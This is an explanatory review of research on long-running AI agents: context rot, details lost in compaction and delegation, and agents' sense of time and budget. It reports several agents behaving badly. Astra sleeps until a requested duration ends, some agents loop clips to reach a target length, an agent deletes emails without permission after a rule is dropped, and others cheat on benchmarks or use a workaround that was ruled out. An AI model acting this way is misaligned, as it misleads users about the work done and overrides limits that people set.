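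For agents, the evidence is more mixed. *Beyond Memory* (2026) reports that all three models tested on LOCA-Bench generally succeeded less often as the description of the agent's environment grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that long web searches by four flagship models often ended inconclusively. Methods that managed the context led the agents to explore further.

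*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that limiting agents' context made them perform worse, the opposite of what context rot would predict, so it attributes the decline in performance to the number of steps. This fits Vending-Bench, where agents' businesses did not tend to collapse when the context window filled up. But limiting the context can also remove information that an agent needs, so the result doesn't show that long contexts are harmless.

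### Keeping a checklist outside the context

An agent can avoid several of these problems if its requirements are in a file and the harness presents them one at a time. The harness gives the agent one requirement, such as a correction, along with the material it concerns, then records the outcome and moves on to the next. Each requirement then appears at the end of a short context, with no similar or outdated items beside it, and the agent doesn't have to notice unprompted that it applies. The file also shows how much work is left.

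Small batches would help even without a second check. If the 400 corrections were as easy as Eliav's rules, Sonnet 5 would miss between two and three of them when working in forty batches of ten. It would still complete the whole list only about 8% of the time, so it also needs to go back over the list. If the agent that completes 95% of the items on its first pass fixes 95% of what remains on each further pass, the expected number of undone items falls from 20 to 1, and then to 0.05. The chance of a complete list rises to 37% after the second pass and 95% after the third. This works only if the agent misses items by chance, rather than because it can't perceive the faults.

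*Beyond Memory* comes closest to measuring the effect of such a list. Its system keeps a record of the environment's current state and the requirements still to be met, and updates it after each observation. At 256,000 tokens, agents with this record outperformed the strongest alternative by 10.67 to 16 percentage points. The system also checks its updates for consistency and watches for stalled progress, so the list of requirements may account for only part of the gain. A simpler remedy is to repeat the instructions at the end of the prompt. In a 2026 experiment that Kutomanov cites, this restored compliance to 90–100% in many cases.

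Some evidence also supports working in small pieces. For a job with 100 pairs of files to compare, the programmer in *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* recommends giving agents five pairs per conversation. When given more, Claude Code would examine one or two carefully, then write a script to compare the rest. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from real agent applications, which averaged about 12 constraints, and also suggests splitting long instructions into shorter subtasks. Sandlund trained a small model to divide a document among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On Oolong texts of 40,000 tokens or more, it did about as well as GPT-5.4 reading the whole text at once. Without this training, models used the same tools badly. Some read the entire document anyway, or passed on the original question unchanged.

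It is therefore safer for the harness to open the list than to rely on the agent to remember it. The agent's report that an item is done is also weak evidence. In a test with ten simultaneous instructions, reviewed by Kutomanov, 66% of responses met all ten according to a model acting as judge, but only 21% did according to a program.

Some requirements also can't be listed as single tasks. "Remove the wristwatch from shot 212" is one job, but "no modern objects" applies to all 849 clips in the film. Ten such rules would require 8,490 checks, and the agent would have to repeat some whenever it regenerated a clip.

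## How details are lost in summaries, restarts and delegation

An agent that overlooks a detail may still find it later if it is in the context window. When a long run no longer fits in the context window, the agent has to work from a summary, files, or other agents' reports. A detail missing from all of these can no longer affect the run.

### Compaction step by step

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually start compaction when the text fills 90% to 95% of the context window. The harness pauses the task and asks the model for a summary. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026), for example, requests a "handoff summary for another agent" that covers progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps. The harness then replaces the history with the summary and tells the agent to continue.

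Harnesses differ in what they keep besides the summary. The harness in *RECAP* keeps the original task word for word, along with the latest action and its result. In OpenCode, the harness that Salle and colleagues used, the summary replaces the user's messages too, so a rule in the first message is lost unless the model repeats it in the summary.

The model has to guess what it will need later, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that nobody can detect a wrong guess from the summary alone. Suppose an agent tries a caching library, finds that it corrupts data under heavy load, and removes it. The summary might list the features that now work but leave out the library. Hours later, when the program turns out to be slow, the agent may install the same library again. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed.

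When a summary drops an unusual rule, the agent falls back on the usual practice. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave a model 20 unusual project rules, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of the default three. After three compactions it had lost more than half of them, but it carried on confidently and broke the missing rules. In another test, the researchers had Claude summarise 2,000 facts about drugs and then asked about them. Claude admitted that it lacked the answer to 60% of the questions, and made nothing up. It could recognise that a fact was missing when asked about it, but nobody asks an agent about its rules during ordinary work.

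### How losses add up

If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten (0.95^10). Of 20 such details, about eight would be lost on average, and all 20 would survive in only about one run in 28,500. A lost detail is usually lost permanently, because the model writes each summary from the previous one. When Salle and colleagues set compaction to begin at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At the same 95% rate, a detail would have a 46% chance of surviving 15 compactions and a 24% chance of surviving 28.

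Three experiments measured the repeated loss of details. Zahn and Chana counted how many of their 20 rules remained. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues asked 1,146 questions about ten long conversations on software projects. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating and checked which rules each summary still contained.

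| Share remaining | After 1 compaction | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project rules (Zahn and Chana) | 91% | 46% | – |
| Correct answers about a project (Dennis and colleagues) | 43% | 37% | – |
| Rules against cheating (Salle and colleagues) | 69% | – | 36% |

The rate of loss varies from one compaction to the next. In Salle and colleagues' data, the first summary dropped nearly a third of the rules, but about 93% of the remaining rules survived each later compaction up to the tenth. Some details are probably easier to lose than others, and those go first. Zahn and Chana found the opposite, a much larger loss at the second compaction than at the first.

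The table may exaggerate some of the losses. Dennis and colleagues' model answered 90% of the questions correctly with the full conversation available, and far fewer after the first compaction. Context rot may have contributed to that drop, because the researchers added about 60,000 tokens of new conversation each time and the model had only 7 billion parameters. The figure for ten compactions probably comes mostly from the two GPT models, which compacted most often and dropped the most rules.

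### Which details disappear

Salle and colleagues measured what compaction removes by extracting 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They dropped only 6% of feature requirements, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. The agent can rediscover a requested feature from its traces in the code, but an instruction such as "Don't touch the billing module" leaves no traces there.

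The three anti-cheating rules were also of this kind, and the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex still dropped all three in 80% of its summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 never dropped all three, and left out an average of about half a rule per summary.

The agents' scores hardly reflected these losses, so an agent can lose its rules and still do well on a benchmark that scores only the finished product. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent compaction made no measurable difference, because the goal was fixed and the agents could reread their own files. But GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on one benchmark, where agents reproduce research papers. It scored 0.38 when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or more.

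The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not cause it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, provide better evidence that a dropped rule changes behaviour. They asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, adding "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when told only to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of those 30. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary had dropped the rule, compared with 8% of those where it had kept it. These percentages are rough because the sessions came from only 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the message.

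In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into conversations that were mostly about 100,000 tokens long. On average, only 17% of the constraints remained after one compaction. The model was more likely to keep a constraint that appeared near the end of the conversation or was labelled as important, but in one set of agent conversations, labelling only raised gpt-oss-120b's retention from 9% to 22%.

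The 17% is far below the 81% from real coding sessions, partly because Wang and colleagues built many of their conversations by joining separate ones together. A summariser might reasonably treat an isolated instruction in such a conversation as unimportant. That can't explain the whole gap, because no summariser kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in software bug reports. Wang and colleagues also tested mostly smaller, open-weight models, which probably explains much of the rest. The 81% is more relevant to a current coding agent.

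### Periodic summaries in web research

A summary also removes clutter, which can let an agent search for longer. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) found that web-research agents often failed because they filled their context windows with irrelevant pages, ran out of tool calls or stopped early. The paper's harness, SLIM, summarizes the whole conversation after a fixed number of tool calls. It also shows the agent short excerpts of search results and lets it choose which pages to open.

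With OpenAI's o3, SLIM answered 56% of a sample of questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. The best open-source alternative answered 48% and used several times as many tool calls. SLIM also changed how the agent searched, so the improvement isn't due to the summaries alone. These scores are out of date, as GPT-6 Astra now reaches 91.5% on BrowseComp.

In 31% of all SLIM runs, or about 70% of the failed ones, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the search but the agent didn't use it. A summary may have dropped some of these answers, and the agent may have seen others without recognising them. Yen and colleagues' categories don't separate these two cases.

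### Restarting from files

After a crash or a deliberate fresh start, a new instance of the model may not even have a summary. Saplin's *Long-Horizon Agents Are Here. Full Autopilot Isn't* describes a common setup in which the harness starts fresh agents in a loop. Each agent works out the state of the project from a progress file, a task list and the version history, a record of every saved change to the files. Carlini's compiler project and Google's film crews also depended on files to pass work from one agent to the next.

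Files often don't show how far anyone has checked their contents. A new agent that finds a function in the code can't tell from the function alone whether its predecessor tested it or was halfway through rewriting it. Version history contains only what the earlier agent committed, so if that agent spent two hours on an approach and deleted the code before committing it, the history has no record of the attempt.

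A good progress file therefore records failures as well as achievements. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematics into proofs a computer can check. Its coordinating agent can give a new agent a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples, so the new agent doesn't try to prove them again. This works only if the list has been kept up to date.

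### What a subagent never hears

In the same system, a subagent can't see the coordinator's conversation and acts only on the instructions, notes and files it receives. A subagent can also leave out information when it reports back. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a coordinator asked a subagent for growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated access, but the subagent didn't report this, so the coordinator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

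An agent can divide a project sensibly and still lose some of its requirements. Suppose it splits a historical film into 20 scenes and gives each to a subagent. A rule such as "no modern objects" then has to appear in all 20 briefs. If the agent has a 97% chance of including the rule in each brief, there is only a 54% chance that all 20 contain it. The agent can avoid this by putting the rule in a file that every subagent has to read.

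A required running time of 100 minutes is harder to delegate, because no single scene can meet it. Every subagent could deliver a good scene and the film could still be far too short. Some agent has to add up the scene lengths, compare the total with the original request and send work back. No agent is assigned to do this if the coordinator lists only scenes as subtasks.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in software projects when they compared three coding agents with and without subagents on 354 tasks. In one run, Kimi Code had to rebuild a software package. It assigned the parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a test client to five subagents but left the core module unassigned, and the package passed none of the official tests. In another run, Kimi Code assigned the commands of a program for processing biological sequences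 to 20 subagents. It waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours, but the whole task had a 40-minute limit. It never reached the final assembly and testing, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Even complete instructions don't guarantee that different agents' work will fit together. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), a single agent scored 88.6% on coding tasks with full specifications, but the score fell to 58.2% when two or more agents shared the work. Agents that couldn't see the shared setup code had to infer compatible data structures, and sometimes chose different ones. One faulty part can also cause other agents' correct work to fail. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) found this in 39% of runs in which teams of agents built software. For example, if nobody could log in, the features behind the login page failed their tests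 too.

### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

A handoff can mention a requirement but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. One agent notices that the approval is missing, but the handoff describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent tries to send the document.

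Sun and colleagues tested this with invented office tasks. The next agent never took the forbidden action when the handoff included the original restriction unchanged, but did so 61% of the time when the handoff presented the problem as somebody else's responsibility. The researchers created these handoffs deliberately, so the rates don't show how often agents break restrictions this way in ordinary work.

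They also added a full description of the restriction to 64 damaged handoffs, stating that work must stop, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. Telling the next agent to check for authorisation, without correcting the handoff, reduced the rate to 1.6%. The outcome then looks fine, but the handoff is still wrong, and the next agent to read it may not perform the check.

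### How much failure comes from lost information

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) was an influential early attempt to classify the failures of agent teams. The researchers examined seven popular systems and identified 14 types of failure. Teams often did little better than single agents. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, but those rates come from older models and are weak evidence of how current ones perform.

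A more recent study by Li and colleagues suggests that missing information causes only a small share of coordination failures. Annotators read all 1,062 runs in which the agents could use subagents, and found 804 such failures. Incomplete briefs, missing agreements between subagents and information lost in handoffs accounted for 29. Another 16 involved work that no agent was responsible for. In 213, agents overwrote or interfered with each other's files, and in 154 they started more subagents than the budget allowed. The count may understate missing requirements, since an overwritten file is easier to notice than an omission from a brief.

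Subagents helped on some of the largest projects. On the benchmark with the longest projects, Claude Code completed six of the 28 tasks when it could delegate and two when it couldn't. On 100 ordinary bug fixes, however, delegation lowered its success rate from 83% to 59%. A coordinator may also break a rule it still has. In Saplin's experiments in early 2026, lead agents ignored the instructions on delegating and sometimes used the workaround he had ruled out.

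### What the remedies preserve

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it can't preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Original task kept word for word | The user's first instructions | Later corrections and the agent's discoveries |
| Separate list of the user's constraints | Rules from any point in the conversation | The agent's own discoveries |
| Progress file | Whatever the agent wrote down | Anything it considered unimportant |
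| Version history | Every saved change | Abandoned work and spoken instructions |
| Searchable record of earlier context | The exact wording of the history | The agent's awareness that it should look |
| Durable execution | The results of completed steps after a crash | Any assurance that those steps were right |

Keeping a separate list of constraints has the strongest experimental support. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy out any lasting constraint and add the list to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, agents followed the constraints 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone. But in the email experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the researchers restated the rule.

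Salle and colleagues found that saving an agent's complete history didn't improve scores. Before each compaction, their harness wrote the entire history to a file and put the file's location in the summary. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research-paper tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The file may not have helped because an agent that has forgotten a rule has no particular reason to search for it.

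GPT-6 Astra combines the two approaches in Codex. It keeps notes across context windows, so it doesn't have to compress everything repeatedly into one summary. It can also search its earlier windows for requirements and test results that it didn't write down. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature in September 2026 and didn't report its effect separately. The notes could remind Astra to search, which the saved files in Salle and colleagues' experiment may not have done.

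Durable execution protects an agent against crashes. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, uses the example of an agent that orders parts, waits two days for a manager's approval and then three weeks for delivery. The software records the result of every step that affects the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again, skips the completed steps and restores their results, so the agent doesn't have to request the same quotes twice. If the crash comes after the agent places an order but before the software records it, a retry could place a second order unless the supplier's system recognises the duplicate. The software also restores a mistaken order just as it would a correct one, and the restored quotes won't show that the supplier has since raised the price.

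## Judging time, both the agent's own and that of the work it makes

An agent may never know how long its work took, because the text of a run can contain every instruction and result but no timings. Agents also misjudge the length of what they make, as Fable did when it planned a 49-minute feature film.

"A sense of time" covers forecasting how long a task will take, working for as long as the user asked, estimating the time already spent, and judging how long a film or a speech will run. An agent can be good at one of these abilities and bad at the others.

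### Tokens and seconds

A tool result that arrives an hour after the previous one gives the model the same input as one that arrives immediately, unless the text includes the time. The model also has no information about its own speed, which depends on where it runs. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a company's online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card.

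A model learns from its training how long many jobs take people, and this seems to shape its guesses about how long it will take itself. Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing or debugging a function. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The estimates of two small open-weight models had no reliable relation to the real times.

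GPT-5 also seemed to confuse difficulty with duration. In eleven pairs of tasks, the task that sounded harder took less time, and GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task in only two. Random guessing would have got five or six right. The test was demanding, since the tasks in one pair took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

Agents usually have more information about time than a model without tools does. Test programs print lines such as "Finished in 2.34s", file listings show when each file last changed, and an agent with a terminal can run a command to get the time. But the agent has to check these sources, and a long stretch of thinking between two tool calls leaves no timestamp.

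### Working for as long as the user asked

A user might tell an agent to spend an hour improving a program. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether current agents would then work for an hour, an ability it calls duration-following. The 222 tasks came from 18 existing benchmarks and ranged from exam questions and slide editing to software projects and training a small model.

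Each agent attempted every task three times, each time in a fresh session with a different requested duration. Each duration was typically four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, so that an agent would usually face both too little time and too much. Requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The researchers told the agent to work "for a full" period and do the task as well as it could. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits and timed each run from outside the agent's container. Agents could check a clock and could work past the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the task's longest requested duration.

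| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Claude Code | Codex | Codex |
| Ended within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical error | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times more | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

In the typical error, a run that takes half the requested time and one that takes double both count as off by a factor of two. The last row compares runs of the same task. If runtime grows as the request to the power β, asking for 16 times as much time multiplies the runtime by 16^β. The fitted values of β were 0.24 for Fable, 0.58 for Sol and 0.90 for Astra, where 1 would be perfect.

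Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on the shortest requests, where the 5% margin can be less than four seconds. Fable missed by much more. It usually ran long on each task's shortest request, at a median of 1.8 times the requested time, and usually stopped early on the longest, at a median of 0.3 times.

People also tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones, a pattern called Vierordt's law, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko have a simpler explanation for Fable, which is that it mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever the user asks for. If a question needs two minutes, Fable will run over when asked to take 75 seconds and finish far too early when asked to take 20 minutes.

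Open-ended work was an exception, because there is always something more to improve. On the five open-ended benchmarks, Fable's β was 0.77, compared with 0.16 on the other thirteen. When asked to spend 10, 40 and 150 minutes on one optimisation problem, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. It worked longer when asked to, but still used less than half the requested time on every attempt.

### Whether the harness explains the difference

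Fable ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and the other two models ran in OpenAI's, Codex, so the harness might have caused the gap. To test this, the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, requesting runtimes of up to 80 minutes. Fable ended on time in 1% of runs in Codex and 5% in Claude Code. Astra ended on time in 61% of runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code, but its runtime in Claude Code still followed the requested time closely, with a β of 0.78. Changing the model moved β by about 0.7, while changing the harness moved it by about 0.15.

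Part of Astra's drop may have come from the service used for the swapped runs. Astra's steps took a median of 25 seconds there, which makes precise timing difficult in a 75-second request.

The swapped runs also show why giving an agent a clock isn't enough. In both harnesses, Fable did most of its thinking before it first checked the time, then counted the requested period from that moment. On one chemistry question with a requested time of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock to pace itself, and answered at fifteen minutes.

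### Filling the time without working

An agent can also end a run on time by waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 Astra runs that ended on time, excluding runs on exam questions. In 11, Astra was still improving the result or running a necessary job in the last fifth of the run. In 24, it was re-checking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish, then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol slept at the end of three of its 13 such runs. Fable was doing real work at the end of all four of its on-time runs, but four is too few to draw much from.

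Whether sleeping is a fault depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks for an hour of work on an exam question has probably asked for the wrong thing. An agent that sleeps through that hour at least uses fewer tokens than one that checks the same answer thirty times. If the task is a program that still has bugs, sleeping wastes the hour. In either case, a user who sees only the runtime would think the agent had worked throughout.

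### Whether bad pacing causes failure

In *AgentTime*, giving agents more time usually didn't raise their scores, which suggests that stopping too soon isn't the main reason they fail at long tasks. The longest time requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet for all three agents, about two-thirds of the tasks got the same score at both. Astra worked about twelve times longer when asked for the longest time than for the shortest, and scored higher on 23% of tasks. It scored lower on about 13%, presumably because results vary from run to run. If chance raises scores as often as it lowers them, the extra time itself improved only about one task in ten.

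Being on time wasn't closely linked to doing good work either. On the tasks where the researchers could compare all three agents, Fable averaged 54.6% and Sol 55.6%, although Sol was on time nearly ten times as often. Astra averaged 61.9%, but its margin of error overlaps with the others'.

So a poor sense of runtime probably explains few failures on tasks like these. But many of the tasks left little room for improvement. Nearly a quarter were exam questions, which the agents mostly got right. Stopping early did lower scores on some longer jobs. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, and the agents attempted each combination of task and duration only once, so there is little evidence about projects that take days.

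*AgentTime* also measures only the total time, so it wouldn't detect an agent that worked for exactly ten hours but spent nine of them on one minor feature. The experiment imposed no real deadline, so it can't show what happens when an agent misses one. Kimi Code clearly failed at pacing when it didn't assemble its program before a 40-minute limit.

### Forecasting and looking back

The same three agents also predicted how long each of the 222 tasks would take them, then did the tasks in separate sessions with no requested duration. The median prediction was 15 minutes for all three, but the median runtimes were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Predictions were too high for 63% of Fable's tasks, 66% of Astra's and 83% of Sol's. People usually do the opposite and underestimate how long their own work will take, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy.

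Astra kept to requested durations within a factor of 1.2, but its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9. Keeping to a duration seems to require little more than checking a clock and acting on it, whereas forecasting requires knowing what the work will involve. Sol's forecasts rose almost in proportion to its actual runtimes but were about three times too long on average, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error.

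A constant guess can also look accurate by luck. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked two earlier agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch and to forecast how long each would take. Both agents guessed around an hour and a half for most programs and could not tell short jobs from long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its guesses looked far too long.

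The agents do allow somewhat for being faster than people. In another preliminary test, Fable 5's time estimates for a skilled professional were about four times those for itself. For one large program, it predicted that it would need eight hours and the professional would need 4,000.

The agents were much better at judging how long finished work had taken, at least while they could see the record of it. The researchers asked each agent how long it had spent on each of 23 finished tasks. When Sol could see the full session, it was typically wrong by only 7%, even without a clock tool. When the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit signs of time, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Without those questions, the three agents were typically off by a factor of between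 1.4 and 2.0.

The agents therefore seem to read the time from the record rather than remember it. The record's length is also a clue to runtime. In one set of 200 Claude Code runs, the number of visible events correlated with true runtime slightly better than the agents' own reports did (0.91 against 0.86). *AgentTime* didn't test compaction, but a summary that keeps the decisions and drops the timestamps would probably make an agent worse at judging how long it has been working.

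### Acting on old information

Elapsed time also determines whether an agent can still rely on what it read earlier. An hour after looking them up, it can reuse the radius of the Earth but not a share price. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on it. They varied the time between the lookup and the question, and asked people whether the agent should look again or answer at once.

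Each of the 18 models' scores was the average of two rates: how often the model looked something up again when people thought it should, and how often it didn't when people thought it shouldn't. Guessing would score 50%, and without timestamps the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. The timestamps made most models look things up more often in both situations, so the models hadn't learned which facts go stale. The models also looked things up more in conversations with more turns, as if they were using the number of messages to estimate roughly how much time had passed.

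Reasoning barely helped, apparently because it seldom dealt with time. Timestamps came up in the Qwen3 models' reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect, and detailed rules with examples helped only a few strong reasoning models. Training small open-weight models on the human preferences produced very large gains, so the problem seems fixable. However, the models in this study are now old.

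Newer agents still have trouble when the world changes while they wait. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Words to World*, tested agents that control a simulated smart home, where a task might involve running a device for a set period and then checking the room. Fifteen tasks had timing requirements. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code met all of these requirements on ten tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex each did so on eight. The agents often scheduled an action correctly, but the device was in the wrong state when the time came, or the room hadn't reached its target by the deadline. Astra's skill at working for a requested time evidently doesn't extend to all tasks that involve timing.

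### Deadlines that agents can't see approaching

An agent can use a deadline only if it notices the deadline getting closer. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this. Pairs running GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached agreement in 4% of negotiations when they were told only the total time at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the seconds remaining. The agents made about equally generous offers in both cases, but they were much more likely to accept an offer when they could see the remaining time.

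The agents could have worked out how many messages they had time for, but they didn't. Their messages averaged 93 words, which take 37 seconds at 150 words a minute, so a four-minute negotiation has room for about six. When the researchers set a limit of six messages instead of a time limit, the same model reached agreement in 98% of negotiations, so it was able to negotiate quickly enough.

Knowing the time was only part of the difficulty, though. Repeatedly warning the agents to act with urgency, without stating the time left, produced more agreements than the countdown did. The best remedy also varied by model. In a later batch, the researchers told the agents to calculate the remaining time before each move. With this instruction, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached agreement 36% of the time, compared with 24% with a countdown and 2% with neither. GPT-5-mini reached agreement 14% of the time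 with the same instruction, slightly less than its 16% with no help.

Simple deadlines are safer to check with ordinary code than with a model. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose actions such as refreshing stored data once it had expired. The model chose correctly 99% of the time when the elapsed time was written in the prompt, and 93% when the time was fed directly into its internal activations. The researchers still recommend ordinary code for such checks, since a program can compare two numbers without error.

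### Budgets and doomed attempts

Agents also have to judge how much budget a task will need, in tokens, money or turns. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with puzzles, web research, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They let an agent finish a task without a limit, then replayed its run to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible.

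In all four settings, all five models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. The *AgentTime* forecasts, by contrast, were mostly too high. Both results can be right, because the studies used different models and mostly had them estimate different quantities. An agent may overestimate minutes because it draws on human working times, and underestimate the remaining work because it expects its current approach to succeed, but neither study tested this explanation.

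The optimism matters most in runs that will fail. After such runs had used 60% of their budget, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time, and they mostly recognised failure only in the final fifth. This is some of the best evidence for Chan's suggestion that agents persist with failing approaches.

Even these late warnings are useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible. The rule would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving across all runs is smaller. If 30% of runs fail, and failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones, the rule saves between 8% and 19% of all tokens, which has to be weighed against the value of the lost successes.

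Training quickly improved some of these judgments. A small Qwen model could tell whether a puzzle was still solvable 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% afterwards. Its estimates of the remaining budget improved less. The ranges it gave contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. Models tested on a different kind of task kept only 17% to 36% of their trained score.

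### How long the finished work will be

A film's running time doesn't depend on how fast the agent works, and the agent can estimate much of it with arithmetic. *The House on the Borderland* has 50,945 words and takes five hours as an audiobook, which is about 170 words a minute. At that rate, an eight-second shot holds 22 or 23 words. A film with 49 minutes of speech holds about 8,300 words, or 16% of the book, and one with an hour and three quarters holds 35%.

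An adaptation doesn't have to speak the whole text aloud. A film can show in two seconds a house that the novelist described in a paragraph, and it can drop scenes. The 16% therefore doesn't prove that 49 minutes was too short, but it does show how much the storyboard had to compress. Each minute of film had to cover about 1,040 words of the novel, compared with 485 in the longer version, so an eight-second shot had to cover about 139 words instead of 65. The mistake that led to the short running time may also have caused some of the overcrowded shots, because a plan with too few minutes has to fit too much story into each shot.

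The film Fable planned was too short, but Fable apparently added up its running time correctly. In a comment on *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, the maker explains that Fable wrote the storyboard for clips of known length, so its estimate of the running time was exact. The maker also thought that human film-makers would have expanded large parts of the film.

The length of speech is harder to calculate in advance because it depends on the voice. Suppose an agent writes 13,000 words of narration for a 100-minute film, assuming 130 words a minute. If the synthetic voice speaks at 108 words a minute, the narration takes just over 120 minutes, and the film grows by a fifth if its shots are extended to fit the narration. A film narrated only half the time would grow by a tenth. At the slower speed, a 17-word line meant to fit into eight seconds of a shot would take nearly nine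 and a half.

If a shot in a video is shorter than its narration, the voice runs into the next shot or stops mid-sentence. Trilogy AI's *The Bug That Kept Cutting Our AI Videos Off Mid-Sentence* describes narration that was cut off because it was longer than the video's planned timeline, and the software that produced the video stopped where the timeline ended. An agent can avoid this by generating the speech first, measuring the audio file, and setting the length of the shot to match.

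Fable made the opposite mistake too, when it scripted 30 seconds of narration for 40 seconds of footage. The ten-second gap had room for another 28 words at the audiobook's pace. A program can easily find such a gap, but filling it isn't always right. One of the Editors in Google's film competition deliberately left eight seconds of silence around a line.

Audio description, the spoken account of a film's pictures for people who can't see them, combines both problems. *Reframed* (Sterner, Lapata and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an editorial task because each description has to fit into a gap in the dialogue and include only what the audience needs to follow the story. A four-second gap holds ten words at 150 words a minute. An agent can easily count ten words, but it has to understand the plot to choose them.

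A target length can also lead an agent to pad its work. In the *VAHBench* experiments, some agents reached the target episode length by looping or stretching their clips, much as Astra slept until its time was up. Their episodes would have passed a check of running time alone.

### What a clock or calculator can't decide

| Fault | What software can establish | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
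| The agent stops before the requested time | How much time is left | Whether more work would improve the result |
| The agent relies on an old reading | How old the reading is | How quickly that kind of fact changes |
| Narration doesn't match the footage | The exact length of both | Whether to cut words, extend the shot or leave a silence |
| A shot is overcrowded | How many seconds the dialogue needs | How much action a viewer can follow |
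| The film is too short | The total length of the shots | Which scenes deserve more time |

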